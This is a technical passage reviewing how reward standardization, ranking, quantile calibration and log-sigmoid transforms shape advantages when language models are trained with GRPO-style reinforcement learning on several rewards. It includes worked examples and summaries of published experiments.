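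Groups used in practice are too small for standardized rewards to reach the most extreme values. If exactly one of G responses fails, the sample standard deviation is 1/√G, so the gap between a pass and a failure after dividing is √G, which is 4 for a group of 16. At a true pass rate of 0.99, about 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no failure at all. A group of four that does contain one usually has an observed pass rate of 0.75, so a pass gets 0.5 and the failure gets −1.5, whereas the true mean and standard deviation would give 0.10 and −9.95. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias without removing it.

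Dividing by the standard deviation produces the largest gap between the scores of passing and failing responses when nearly all responses pass a criterion or nearly all fail it. Such criteria still don't have the largest total influence, because few responses differ from the rest. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, if a fraction p of responses pass, the average gradient for a prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and to p(1 − p) with centering only. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, a criterion's influence therefore falls to a fifth with the division and to a twenty-fifth without it. Training with the division in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p, so an improvement from 98 to 99 percent counts about four times as much as one from 50 to 51 percent.

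The extra weight helps when the few remaining failures are serious and the check is reliable. If one tool call in a hundred has a missing bracket and crashes the program that reads it, a strong correction is appropriate. The extra weight also helps with hard problems, where the policy should learn as much as possible from a rare success.

Dividing by the standard deviation misleads when the rare failures are checker errors. If every response is well formatted but the checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, those responses each score −9.95 for format. It also misleads when training should focus on a harder criterion. With pass rates of 0.99 for format and 0.5 for correctness, a correct answer in the wrong format totals 1.00 − 9.95 = −8.95, while a wrong answer in the right format totals −0.90.

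### Weak differences and stretched noise

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, even when they are equally good. Suppose real differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of τ to a group's scores, and the model's independent errors contribute a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. Errors then account for σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the variance of the z-scores. That share is about 1 percent if τ = 1 and 80 percent if τ = 0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the z-scores the same spread in both cases.

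He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, mainly criticize GDPO because dividing by a small standard deviation exaggerates small differences. In their example with four responses, one reward has nearly converged, with one response scoring 0.05 above the mean and another 0.05 below. Standardizing turns these differences into +1.41 and −1.41. On a second reward, one response is good and gets 1.73 after standardizing, while the others get −0.58. If the good response is the one that scored 0.05 below the mean on the first reward, its total is 0.32. The response that scored 0.05 above the mean totals 0.84 and ranks higher.

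Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a lower bound on the noise in the gradient. Let g be the expected gradient for prompt x after the division, ĝ its estimate from G responses, and V(x) the variance of the reward. Let σ²(x) be the part of that variance that comes from randomness in scoring a given response. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{V(x)}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\rVert^2 .$$

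With σ²(x) fixed, this minimum rises as the reward variance falls. The proof assumes that responses are independent and that the noise has mean zero for each response and the same variance for every response to the prompt. It uses the true mean and variance of the reward instead of estimates from the group.

These assumptions limit how the bound applies to reward models. V(x) includes σ²(x), so the ratio can't exceed 1 and the minimum levels off as real differences disappear. If the reward model always gives the same response the same score, σ²(x) is zero and the bound is uninformative, however wrong the scores are. The bound applies to environments with random outcomes and to judge models whose verdicts vary from one call to the next. Dividing by the true standard deviation multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so it leaves the signal-to-noise ratio for a single prompt and reward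 unchanged. It does harm by giving a noisy prompt more weight relative to other prompts, or a noisy reward more weight relative to other rewards.

A small reward that isn't noise can also dominate training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Success earned 10 points, while a side reward for predicting the next observation could add at most 0.1 points over an episode. But when every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining variation came from the side reward, and standardizing scaled it up to advantages of about ±7 to ±9. The agents ended with success rates of 0 or 1 percent whether the side reward's coefficient was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01, because the standard deviation shrank with the coefficient. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of training without the side reward.

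In those runs, the side reward was added to the total before standardization. GDPO applies its weights after standardization, so a small weight keeps a reward's influence small.

Dividing by the standard deviation can even reverse which response training favours. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses models that are rewarded for predicting the probability of an event accurately. Suppose the event happens 80 percent of the time, and the two responses in a group predict 0.8 and 0.9. If the reward is the negative squared error, 0.9 scores 0.03 higher when the event happens and 0.17 lower when it doesn't, so the correct prediction of 0.8 scores 0.01 higher on average. Standardizing a group of two makes both gaps the same size. Training then favours the overconfident 0.9, because it scores higher 80 percent of the time. With centering only, the expected advantage stays proportional to the true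 advantage.

### Flat groups, the small constant and outliers

If all the scores in a group are equal, ε makes every z-score zero, which is reasonable, since this reward gives no reason to prefer any response. The other rewards can still train the policy on that prompt. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial failures to groups where every response passes. Adding one failure to eight passes raises each pass's advantage from 0 to 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97, but the paper reports that larger advantages did not improve performance.

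*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* relies on ε to stabilize nearly constant rewards as well as constant ones, but the usual values of ε are too small to stabilize nearly constant rewards. An ε of 0.000001, the default in Wang's ALFWorld runs, changes the z-scores of a reward with a standard deviation of 0.001 by only 0.1 percent. For pass/fail rewards, the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of 16 is 0.25, so ε has practically no effect.

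Outliers cause the opposite problem by making the standard deviation too large. Suppose seven responses have harmlessness scores evenly spaced from 4.0 to 5.2 and an eighth scores −20. Including the eighth shrinks the gap between the best and worst of the other seven from 2.78 standard deviations to 0.14, so that gap has little effect on training. Ranking avoids this because the −20 counts only as last place.

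The outlier's z-score is −2.47, almost the limit for its group. With the sample standard deviation, no z-score in a group of G scores can exceed (G − 1)/√G in absolute value. The limit is 1.5 for four responses, 2.47 for eight and 3.75 for sixteen. A score of −2,000 would therefore get almost the same advantage as −20. Some training programs pool the steps of several long attempts into one group, which raises the limit. Wang's agents had up to 200 scores in a group, so the limit was about 14 and advantages of ±9 were possible.

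### Remedies

Developers can change the denominator or the weight each reward gets after standardization. The table shows each remedy applied to a pass/fail reward, assuming large groups and the same pass rate on every prompt. It omits any final rescaling of the total.

| Method | Gap at p = 0.5 | Gap at p = 0.9 | Gap at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Centering only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
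| Batch-wide standard deviation | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Standard deviation, floor of 0.05 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Z-score weighted by relative spread | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Z-score weighted by room for improvement | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, subtracted the mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation when they trained a judge model at Gnani.AI, which develops models for Indian languages. The judge rates the helpfulness of two responses and names the better one. Its reward is 4 points for naming the right response, minus smaller amounts for inaccurate ratings. In 78 percent of groups, all the sampled verdicts chose the same response, so their rewards differed mainly in these small deductions. The developers left out the division to avoid amplifying those differences, but they don't report a run with it for comparison.

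*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With a bonus for diverse answers, training settled on a split between two answers, and the division shifted that split by up to 0.19. Trained 9B models came within 0.01 of the predicted split.

The main evidence against centering rewards without dividing by the standard deviation comes from Liu and colleagues, who removed the division from GRPO in their tool-calling experiment with the 1.5B model. Average accuracy was 29.3 percent, close to the 30.2 percent with the division. But the model produced the correct format 0 percent of the time, against 76 percent for GRPO with the division, 81 percent for GDPO and 5 percent before training.

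Despite this failure, centering without dividing may still work when rewards have comparable scales. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, and the developers added the two without rescaling them. Centering each reward separately would have made no difference, since the sum of centered rewards equals the centered sum. GRPO with the division learned the format despite the same mismatch, perhaps because only format varied in groups where all responses were equally correct, and the division scaled its small differences up to a standard deviation of one. Liu and colleagues did not test centering after putting both rewards on a common fixed scale. Ichihara and colleagues found that this method works almost as well as standardizing in every group.

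*RAGEN-2* also has a result that favours the division. On FrozenLake, a game in which only reaching the goal earns a point, GRPO reached a peak success rate of 70.9 percent, against 23.2 percent for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On the three other tasks, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. Dr. GRPO also handles response length differently, so the division may not explain the whole difference.

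A developer can subtract each prompt's own mean but divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch. A prompt with an unusually small spread of rewards then keeps its small advantages. But if almost all responses to each prompt get the same score on a criterion, the batch-wide standard deviation is small too. At a pass rate of 0.99 with groups of 16, the advantages of a pass and a failure differ by about 10, compared with about 4 when a group with a single failure uses its own standard deviation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in the ScaleRL study, batch-wide scaling alone brought a modest improvement that grew with batch size.

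In another experiment, Raj and colleagues divided by the standard deviation, but set a floor of 0.05 on the divisor. A reward with a standard deviation of 0.005 then gets advantages a tenth of the usual size. The floor had no effect on pure pass/fail rewards, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation these can have in their groups of eight is 0.35. The right floor depends on the reward's scale, so a developer who multiplies a reward by 10 has to multiply its floor by 10 too.

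*RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance and drops the least informative ones, training only on those with the highest variance. This raised GRPO's peak success rate, averaged over four tasks, from 67.5 to 71.2 percent. With several rewards, a developer would have to apply this filter to each one separately, because a prompt can be informative about correctness but not about format.

Filtering also changes the mix of training data. Raj and colleagues planned to use a judge for 70 percent of their prompts and pass/fail checks for the rest. Their training program discarded groups with identical rewards, which removed 35 to 49 percent of the pass/fail groups and none of the judge-scored groups. As a result, the judge scored about 80 percent of the data actually used for training.

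He et al. keep every reward but weight its z-scores by the reward's batch standard deviation divided by its batch mean. On a function-calling test, this raised GDPO's accuracy from 33.8 to 34.0 percent for a 1.5B model and from 35.6 to 36.6 percent for a 3B model. Plain GRPO scored 36.3 percent with the 3B model, so most of that model's gain only brought GDPO level with GRPO. With a learned reward model, the weight also depends on the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores.

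*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's batch average as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the discount. Suppose a response has z-scores of 2 for format and −1 for correctness. GDPO gives it a total of 1. If the average format reward is 0.95 and the average correctness reward is 0.5, a discount with γ = 1 changes the total to 0.05 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4. In mathematics experiments, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration.

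This discount requires a reward with known limits, which most learned reward models lack. It also requires that the reward can reach the top of its range, but a faulty check may keep it at 0.6 indefinitely. The discount gives almost no weight to the last failures on a criterion that 99 percent of responses meet, so it suits a length target better than a safety requirement.

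## Replacing scores with ranks or quantiles

Standardization depends on the distances between scores, so one extreme score or a very small spread can distort it, whereas a rank depends only on the order of the scores. Developers can rank each response against the rest of its group or compute its quantile, the share of a fixed set of reference responses that it outscores.

### Two procedures

Choi and colleagues call their method Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO). It changes one step of GRPO, the calculation of the advantage:

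1. The policy writes G responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The developer sorts the scores. The best response gets rank ρ = 1 and the worst gets ρ = G.
3. A formula spaces the advantages evenly from 2 to −2:

$$A_j = 2-(\rho_j-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

In a group of eight, the advantages are 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2, whatever the scores are. Choi and colleagues chose the limits of 2 and −2 to match two standard deviations of a z-score. In the earlier group, with seven harmlessness scores between 4.0 and 5.2 and an eighth of −20, standardizing left the best and worst of the seven only 0.14 apart, while ranking puts them 3.43 apart.

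Balashankar and colleagues instead compare each response with samples from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before training. Their method, InfAlign, computes the calibrated reward as follows:

1. Before training, the reference model writes K responses z₁, …, z_K to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. During training, the developer compares each new response y with these stored scores and counts a tie as half a win:

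$$\hat C(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbf 1\{r(x,y)>r(x,z_i)\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{r(x,y)=r(x,z_i)\}\Big).$$

3. The training algorithm uses Ĉ in place of the raw score.

With K = 100 reference responses, a response that outscores 83, ties with 2 and loses to 15 gets 0.84. Balashankar and colleagues used this K, and the extra sampling and scoring took about 29 percent of total training time.

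GOPO's advantages sum to zero in every group, however much the policy has improved. The average calibrated reward is the rate at which the policy's responses beat the reference model's, so it starts near 0.5 and rises as the policy improves. This makes it useful for tracking progress, although GRPO removes the reward level from the advantages by subtracting the group mean.

### Ties and pass/fail rewards

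Choi and colleagues give no rule for tied scores. A program that only sorts the scores will put tied responses in an arbitrary order. If all eight responses pass a format check, such a program still assigns them advantages from 2 to −2, which are all noise. Statisticians usually give tied items the average of their ranks, which would make all eight advantages zero.

Average ranks also show how little ranking does for a pass/fail reward. If k of G responses pass, the passes share the first k places and the failures share the rest. GOPO's formula then gives

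$$A_{\text{pass}}=\frac{2(G-k)}{G-1},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\frac{2k}{G-1}.$$

With scaled average ranks, the gap between passing and failing responses in a group of G is 2G/(G − 1). Subtracting the mean from the original zeros and ones and multiplying by that constant gives the same values. In a group of 16, the gap is 2.13 whether one response fails or fifteen do. With z-scores, it is about 2 when half the responses fail and about 4 when only one does. Average ranks therefore avoid the large penalties for rare failures, but so does subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

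When a developer adds this reward to a ranked reward without ties, failing the check lowers the total as much as dropping G/2 places in a group of G responses. In a group of eight, a badly formatted response must rank four places higher in helpfulness than a well-formatted one to get the same total.

Calibrated rewards behave much the same. If the reference model passes a check with probability q and ties count as half, a pass gets 1 − q/2 and a failure gets (1 − q)/2, so the gap is always one half. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) instead defines the quantile as the share of reference responses that score the same or lower, which counts a tie as a full win. A pass then gets 1 and a failure gets 1 − q, a gap of q. For a format that the reference model gets right 5 percent of the time, the gap would be 0.05, so the format would have little effect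 on the summed reward. The paper treats rewards with few possible values separately, because their quantiles don't follow the standard distribution that the method relies on.

### Two properties and their proofs

Ranks and calibrated rewards don't change when a strictly increasing function m is applied to the scores. Both procedures only compare scores within a prompt, and m preserves these comparisons because r(x, y) > r(x, z) exactly when m(r(x, y)) > m(r(x, z)), and equal scores stay equal. The function m can even differ from prompt to prompt. Like z-scores, ranks and calibrated rewards are therefore unaffected by the per-prompt offset and the unit of measurement, but they are also unaffected by nonlinear increasing transforms such as exponentials and logarithms.

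Balashankar and colleagues also prove that the calibrated rewards of reference responses are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Assume the scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, and the developer knows the reference distribution exactly. Let F(t) be the probability that a reference response scores at most t. The calibrated reward of y is then F(r(x, y)). For any u between 0 and 1, choose the score t at which F(t) = u. A reference response has a calibrated reward of at most u exactly when its score is at most t, which has probability F(t) = u, so the calibrated rewards are uniform.

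At the start of training, every calibrated reward has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/√12 (about 0.29) on every prompt. Standardizing gives different rewards the same mean and standard deviation, while calibrating also gives their distributions the same shape.

The KL penalty also becomes easier to interpret. For a single calibrated reward, the quantiles u of the optimal policy's responses have a density proportional to exp(u/β), so the win rate and the KL divergence depend only on β. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy beats the reference model 90 percent of the time at a KL divergence of 1.30, for any continuous reward and any prompt. Even when all responses to a prompt are about equally good, the policy moves just as far from the reference model, for almost no benefit.

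Matrenok and colleagues use the uniform distribution of calibrated rewards to calculate Z(x), the normalizing constant of the optimal policy, which developers otherwise can't compute. Z(x) equals β(exp(1/β) − 1). They estimate that if raw rewards followed a standard normal distribution, approximating Z(x) reasonably well at β = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. The formula does not apply directly to a sum of several calibrated rewards because, although each is uniform, the distribution of their sum depends on how they correlate. A developer would have to convert the sum to a quantile again.

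### Why order may be enough

The case for ranks is based on Choi and colleagues' argument that a reward model trained on comparisons learns the order of responses more reliably than the distances between their scores. Two reward models that order responses the same way give the same ranks, even if the distances between their scores differ. A developer who has no reason to trust those distances loses little by dropping them.

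Ranking discards the distances between scores, even where they are accurate. The Bradley–Terry loss does fit these distances, because they determine how large a majority of annotators the model predicts will prefer one response to another. Ranking also keeps every mistake in the order. *GRRM* (2026) points out that GRPO relies on the reward model to order the group correctly, and that an inverted pair pushes training in the wrong direction. If the model wrongly scores one response 0.01 points above another, the error barely affects the z-scores in a group with a wide spread, but ranking a group of eight always turns it into an advantage gap of at least 0.57.

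### Adding ranks is a Borda count

In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and each candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the name to Jean-Charles de Borda, who introduced or reintroduced the rule in the 18th century.

Adding GOPO advantages across reward models ranks responses by Borda count, with reward models as voters and responses as candidates. A response ranked ρ among G outscores b = G − ρ others and gets b Borda points from that reward model. GOPO's formula then gives it an advantage of A = 4b/(G − 1) − 2. Its total over n reward models is 4/(G − 1) times its total Borda points, minus 2n, so the response with the most Borda points has the highest total. Weighting the reward models unequally gives a weighted Borda count. Adding calibrated rewards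 does the same, but compares each response with the reference responses instead of the others in its group.

A Borda count is compensatory, meaning that with equal weights, gaining a place on one criterion always makes up for losing a place on another. Suppose one response in a group of eight ranks first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness, so its total is 2 − 2 = 0. Another ranks fourth on one criterion and fifth on the other, so its total is 0.29 − 0.29 = 0. The two tie, although a developer who requires harmlessness would reject the first.

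Ranking limits how much one criterion can make up for another. With raw scores, an absurdly high helpfulness score from a reward model can outweigh any failure on other criteria. After ranking, that score counts only as first place, four points above last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which here means favouring responses that do fairly well on many criteria over those that do outstandingly on one. But a single low rank can't rule a response out, and the result can depend on which other responses are in the group.

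Research on voting gives a reason to expect that ignoring the distances between scores leads to worse choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the utility that a voting rule delivers. If each voter reports only a fixed order, this ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of alternatives, because the rule can't distinguish a strong preference from a near-tie. If voters instead choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, strong preferences produce more consistent choices, and the Borda rule's ratio has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. The voters in these results are users, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy, but they suggest that score gaps contain information about strength of preference, which ranking removes before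 the developer adds the criteria together.

### A trivial difference counts as much as a disaster

In this invented group of four, the helpfulness scores are almost equal and one response is extremely harmful. The last two columns show the totals after transforming each reward separately.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum | Sum of z-scores | Sum of rank advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
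| 1 | 3.03 | −20.0 | −16.97 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.8 | 7.82 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 4.9 | 7.91 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 5.0 | 8.00 | −0.65 | 0 |

The two criteria rank the responses in opposite orders, so every total is zero and training does nothing to discourage response 1. Its lead of 0.01 in helpfulness over response 2 counts as much as its deficit of 24.8 in harmlessness. Standardizing gives response 1 a negative advantage, but it stretches the helpfulness scores so much that response 4's is even lower.

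Ranks don't solve the problem of a nearly converged reward either. In He and colleagues' example, standardizing gave a total of 0.84 to a response slightly ahead on the nearly converged reward and 0.32 to the only response that did well on the other reward. GOPO's formula with average ranks gives them 1.33 and 0, which favors the wrong response even more.

A developer can also space ranks unevenly. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) multiplies a response's advantage by N·q^(N−1), where q is the share of the group that scores lower. This suits a policy that will later write N responses and keep the best. With N = 4, the multiplier is 2.68 for a response that outscores seven-eighths of the group and 0.5 for one that outscores half of it.

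For harmlessness, Balashankar and colleagues stretched the bottom of the scale by using −exp(−10u), where u is the calibrated reward. Raising u from 0 to 0.1 then adds 0.63 to the transformed reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds less than 0.0001. They wanted a policy that stays safe when an attacker samples several responses and picks the worst. In that setting, its win rate was up to 5 percent higher than the best rival method's. The logarithm of u also stretches the bottom. Both functions penalize low-ranked responses heavily on every prompt, even when all the responses are harmless.

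Calibrated rewards also have a ceiling. Any response that outscores all K reference samples gets 1, regardless of how much better it is. If training with K = 100 and β = 0.1 reached its exact optimum, about 9 percent of responses would be at this ceiling. With β = 0.01, the weakest penalty that Balashankar and colleagues used, about half would be. Similarly, all responses that score below the worst reference sample get the minimum reward. Ranking within the group avoids the ceiling because it compares each response with others from the same improved policy.

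### GOPO's experiments

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt, scored by a single reward model. For summarization and chat, GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO policies at the same stage of training. It picked a winner on each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the policy that won most of these criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate in percent, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

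| Model | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, last checkpoint | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55 | 56 | 51 | 52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 51 | 53 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 56 | 53 | 57 |

The averages all favour GOPO, mostly by a small margin. Individual comparisons ranged from 46 to 62 percent, so Choi and colleagues go too far in claiming that GOPO is guaranteed at least a tie whenever training stops. On the instruction-following test, which a program scores, GOPO's best checkpoint did better than GRPO's at every temperature and came earlier in training.

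GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. With the 8B model on summaries, it got there at step 100 of 200. In 52 percent of comparisons, GPT-5 preferred that checkpoint's summaries to the final GRPO policy's.

Some of this speed may come from larger updates. The average squared z-score in a group is 1 if the standard deviation divides by G. For GOPO's advantages, the average square is

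$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 1.71 at G = 8. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of the gradient's random variation grows by the same ratio, assuming that the variation is uncorrelated between responses. The size itself therefore grows by √1.71, or about 1.31. The KL penalty stays the same while the advantages grow, so it also becomes weaker in comparison.

Choi and colleagues report that the KL divergence rises faster with GOPO and attribute this partly to larger gradients. They compare the two methods at equal numbers of steps, so GOPO may win partly because its policy has moved further from the starting model. Multiplying GOPO's advantages by 0.76 would remove the difference in size for groups of eight, but they report no such run. Without it, we can't tell from the win rates how much of the improvement comes from using ranks.

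### InfAlign's experiments

Balashankar and colleagues first tested whether raw scores already behave like quantiles. They took 10 random prompts from a helpfulness dataset, sampled 100 reference responses to each, and plotted each response's score against its rank. The scores would lie on a straight line if they were uniformly distributed, but on most prompts they deviated strongly from it, by amounts that varied between prompts.

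The test shows that the shape of the score distribution varies between prompts, which standardizing can't correct. Balashankar and colleagues call the departure from the line miscalibration, but it doesn't mean the scores were wrong. Even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would depart from the line on any prompt where most responses are about equally good and a few are terrible.

In the main experiments, they used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, to train PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, separately on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization. A larger reward model from the same family served as the judge. They plotted win rate against KL divergence so that a method could not look better just by moving the policy further. Calibrated rewards gave a better trade-off between the two than raw rewards and three specialized methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the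 best of them on summarization. The gains of 3 to 8 percent in the paper's abstract come from a different setting, in which the user samples several responses and keeps the best or worst.

Calibrated rewards have an advantage in this test because their average is the win rate, as measured by the training reward model. The judge's average raw score for helpfulness also rose, which is better evidence that the responses improved. GRPO and training with calibrated rewards had similar standard win rates when both used 100 samples per prompt.

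Balashankar and colleagues added the word "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data and to the start of worse responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models kept higher accuracy than uncalibrated ones. But calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so the higher accuracy must have come from some other difference between the models.

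Matrenok and colleagues also trained on quantiles of a single reward. On LeetCode programming problems, their method raised the average share of tests passed by an 8B model from 20.9 to 32.7 percent. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, reached 30.2 percent. The two methods use different loss functions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantiles.

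### Ranks across several criteria

No published experiment appears to add ranks or quantiles from several separately trained reward models. GOPO and InfAlign each transform a single reward, and Balashankar and colleagues never added their helpfulness and harmlessness rewards together. Two studies come close, but both use one judge model to assess several criteria.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a reward that amounts to a weighted Borda count. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of responses in a group, and each response's reward is the share of the others that it beats. They add these shares across criteria, introducing a new criterion every 100 steps and giving half of the total weight to the newest one. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons per criterion, so this method takes more compute than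 ranking existing scores.

On a fiction-writing test, Qwen3-4B trained with the new method beat the untrained model 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent when trained on absolute rubric scores. On a second writing test, the new method scored 80.9 and the old one 80.3. Unlike the old method, the new one used pairwise comparisons and added criteria gradually, so these results don't isolate the effect of the Borda count.

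In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ways of adding criterion scores without training a policy. In their datasets, each response in a group is labelled with the criteria it meets, and the correct order ranks responses by the number of criteria met. A judge model scores every criterion by how confidently it answers "yes" rather than "no". The ordinal method, RLVR², reduces these scores to wins, ties and losses, fits a Bradley–Terry score for each criterion and averages the results. The table shows the percentage of groups that each method put entirely in the correct order.

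| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Pass/fail marks | Ordinal | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 31.4 | 66.0 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 62.8 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 42.1 |

The ordinal method did worse than raw scores in three of the four settings. A likely reason is that it ranks responses on a criterion even when all of them meet it, so small differences in the judge's confidence count as wins and losses. Pass/fail marks did worst, partly because they produce many tied totals.

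Fan and colleagues' own method, which clips extreme scores, performed best in all four settings. For each prompt, it divides the scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside these two medians to the nearer one. Like ranking, this limits the influence of an extreme score, but it keeps the distances between scores that lie between the medians.

Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on raw scores, clipped scores and the judge's probability of answering "yes". The model's result on a writing test rose from 43.3 out of 100 to 52.2 with clipped scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 45.8 with raw scores. They did not include the ordinal method or pass/fail marks in this experiment.

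## Log-sigmoid and sigmoid transforms of reference-centered rewards

Sigmoid transforms discard only some of the distances between scores, whereas ranking discards them all. For each prompt, the developer chooses a *reference reward*, the score above which a response counts as good enough, and subtracts it from every response's score. A sigmoid or log-sigmoid function then flattens the differences among responses that score far above the reference. Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid version from an explicit training goal, and their derivation also gives a rule for adding several rewards.

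### From a definition of "good" to a reward

The derivation starts with a yes/no judgement. Let G = 1 if a response y is good for the prompt x, and G = 0 otherwise. People may disagree, so each response has a probability p(G = 1 | x, y) of counting as good. Wang and colleagues want a model that writes what the starting policy π₀ would write, given that the result is good. By Bayes' rule, this target is

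$$p(y\mid x,G=1)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(G=1\mid x,y).$$

In principle, a developer could sample from this distribution without training by generating responses with π₀, asking a person to judge each one, and keeping only the approved ones. Wang and colleagues raise the last factor to the power 1/β to make the selection stricter or looser. Setting β = 0.5, for example, squares the factor, as if two independent judges both had to approve.

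Training with a KL penalty leads to the policy π₀(y | x) exp(u(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where u is the reward that the developer supplies. This matches the target if

$$u(x,y)=\log p(G=1\mid x,y).$$

The remaining task is to estimate this probability. If people had labelled single responses as good or bad, a reward model fitted to those labels would give the log-odds of "good", and its sigmoid would be the probability. A Bradley–Terry model only predicts comparisons, so Wang and colleagues define "good" as a comparison too. A response is good if an annotator would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. The model puts the probability of that at σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the score of the reference response. Substituting it gives the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transform:

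$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The result is exact if the Bradley–Terry model holds and training reaches its optimum. In practice, the reference reward is often an estimated quantile of the starting policy's scores instead of the score of one particular response.

### What happens above and below the reference

The next table compares the LSC transform with the plain sigmoid for scores z points above or below the reference. The slope is the gain in transformed reward per extra point of raw score.

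| z | Sigmoid | Slope | Log-sigmoid | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − σ(z), the predicted probability that the reference response would win. The slope is close to 1 for scores far below the reference, so the transform leaves differences between them almost unchanged, but it quickly approaches zero as scores rise above the reference.

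Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so their raw scores differ by log(999/99) = 2.31. With β = 1, training on raw scores makes the second response 10 times more probable relative to the first. The transformed rewards differ by only log(0.999/0.99) = 0.009, which reduces the factor to 1.01. If the reference is already a good response, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

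When a response's probability of winning is close to 0, the raw score and the transformed reward change by nearly the same amount. Raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 again adds 2.31 to the raw score, and adds log 10 = 2.30 to the transformed reward.

The flattening has less effect when the KL penalty β is small. A response that ties with the reference has a transformed reward of −0.69, and no response can exceed 0, so an unbeatable response gains at most a factor of 2^(1/β) over the tied one. This limit is 2 at β = 1 but 1,024 at β = 0.1. Even at β = 0.1, though, the factor between the 0.999 and 0.99 responses is only 1.09 with the transform, compared with 11 billion without it.

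### Why the transformed sum behaves like a logical AND

For several criteria, Wang and colleagues define one yes/no judgement Gᵢ per criterion and aim at responses for which all of them are positive. The reward should then be the log-probability that the response meets every criterion. If the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, this joint probability is the product of the separate ones, and its logarithm is a sum:

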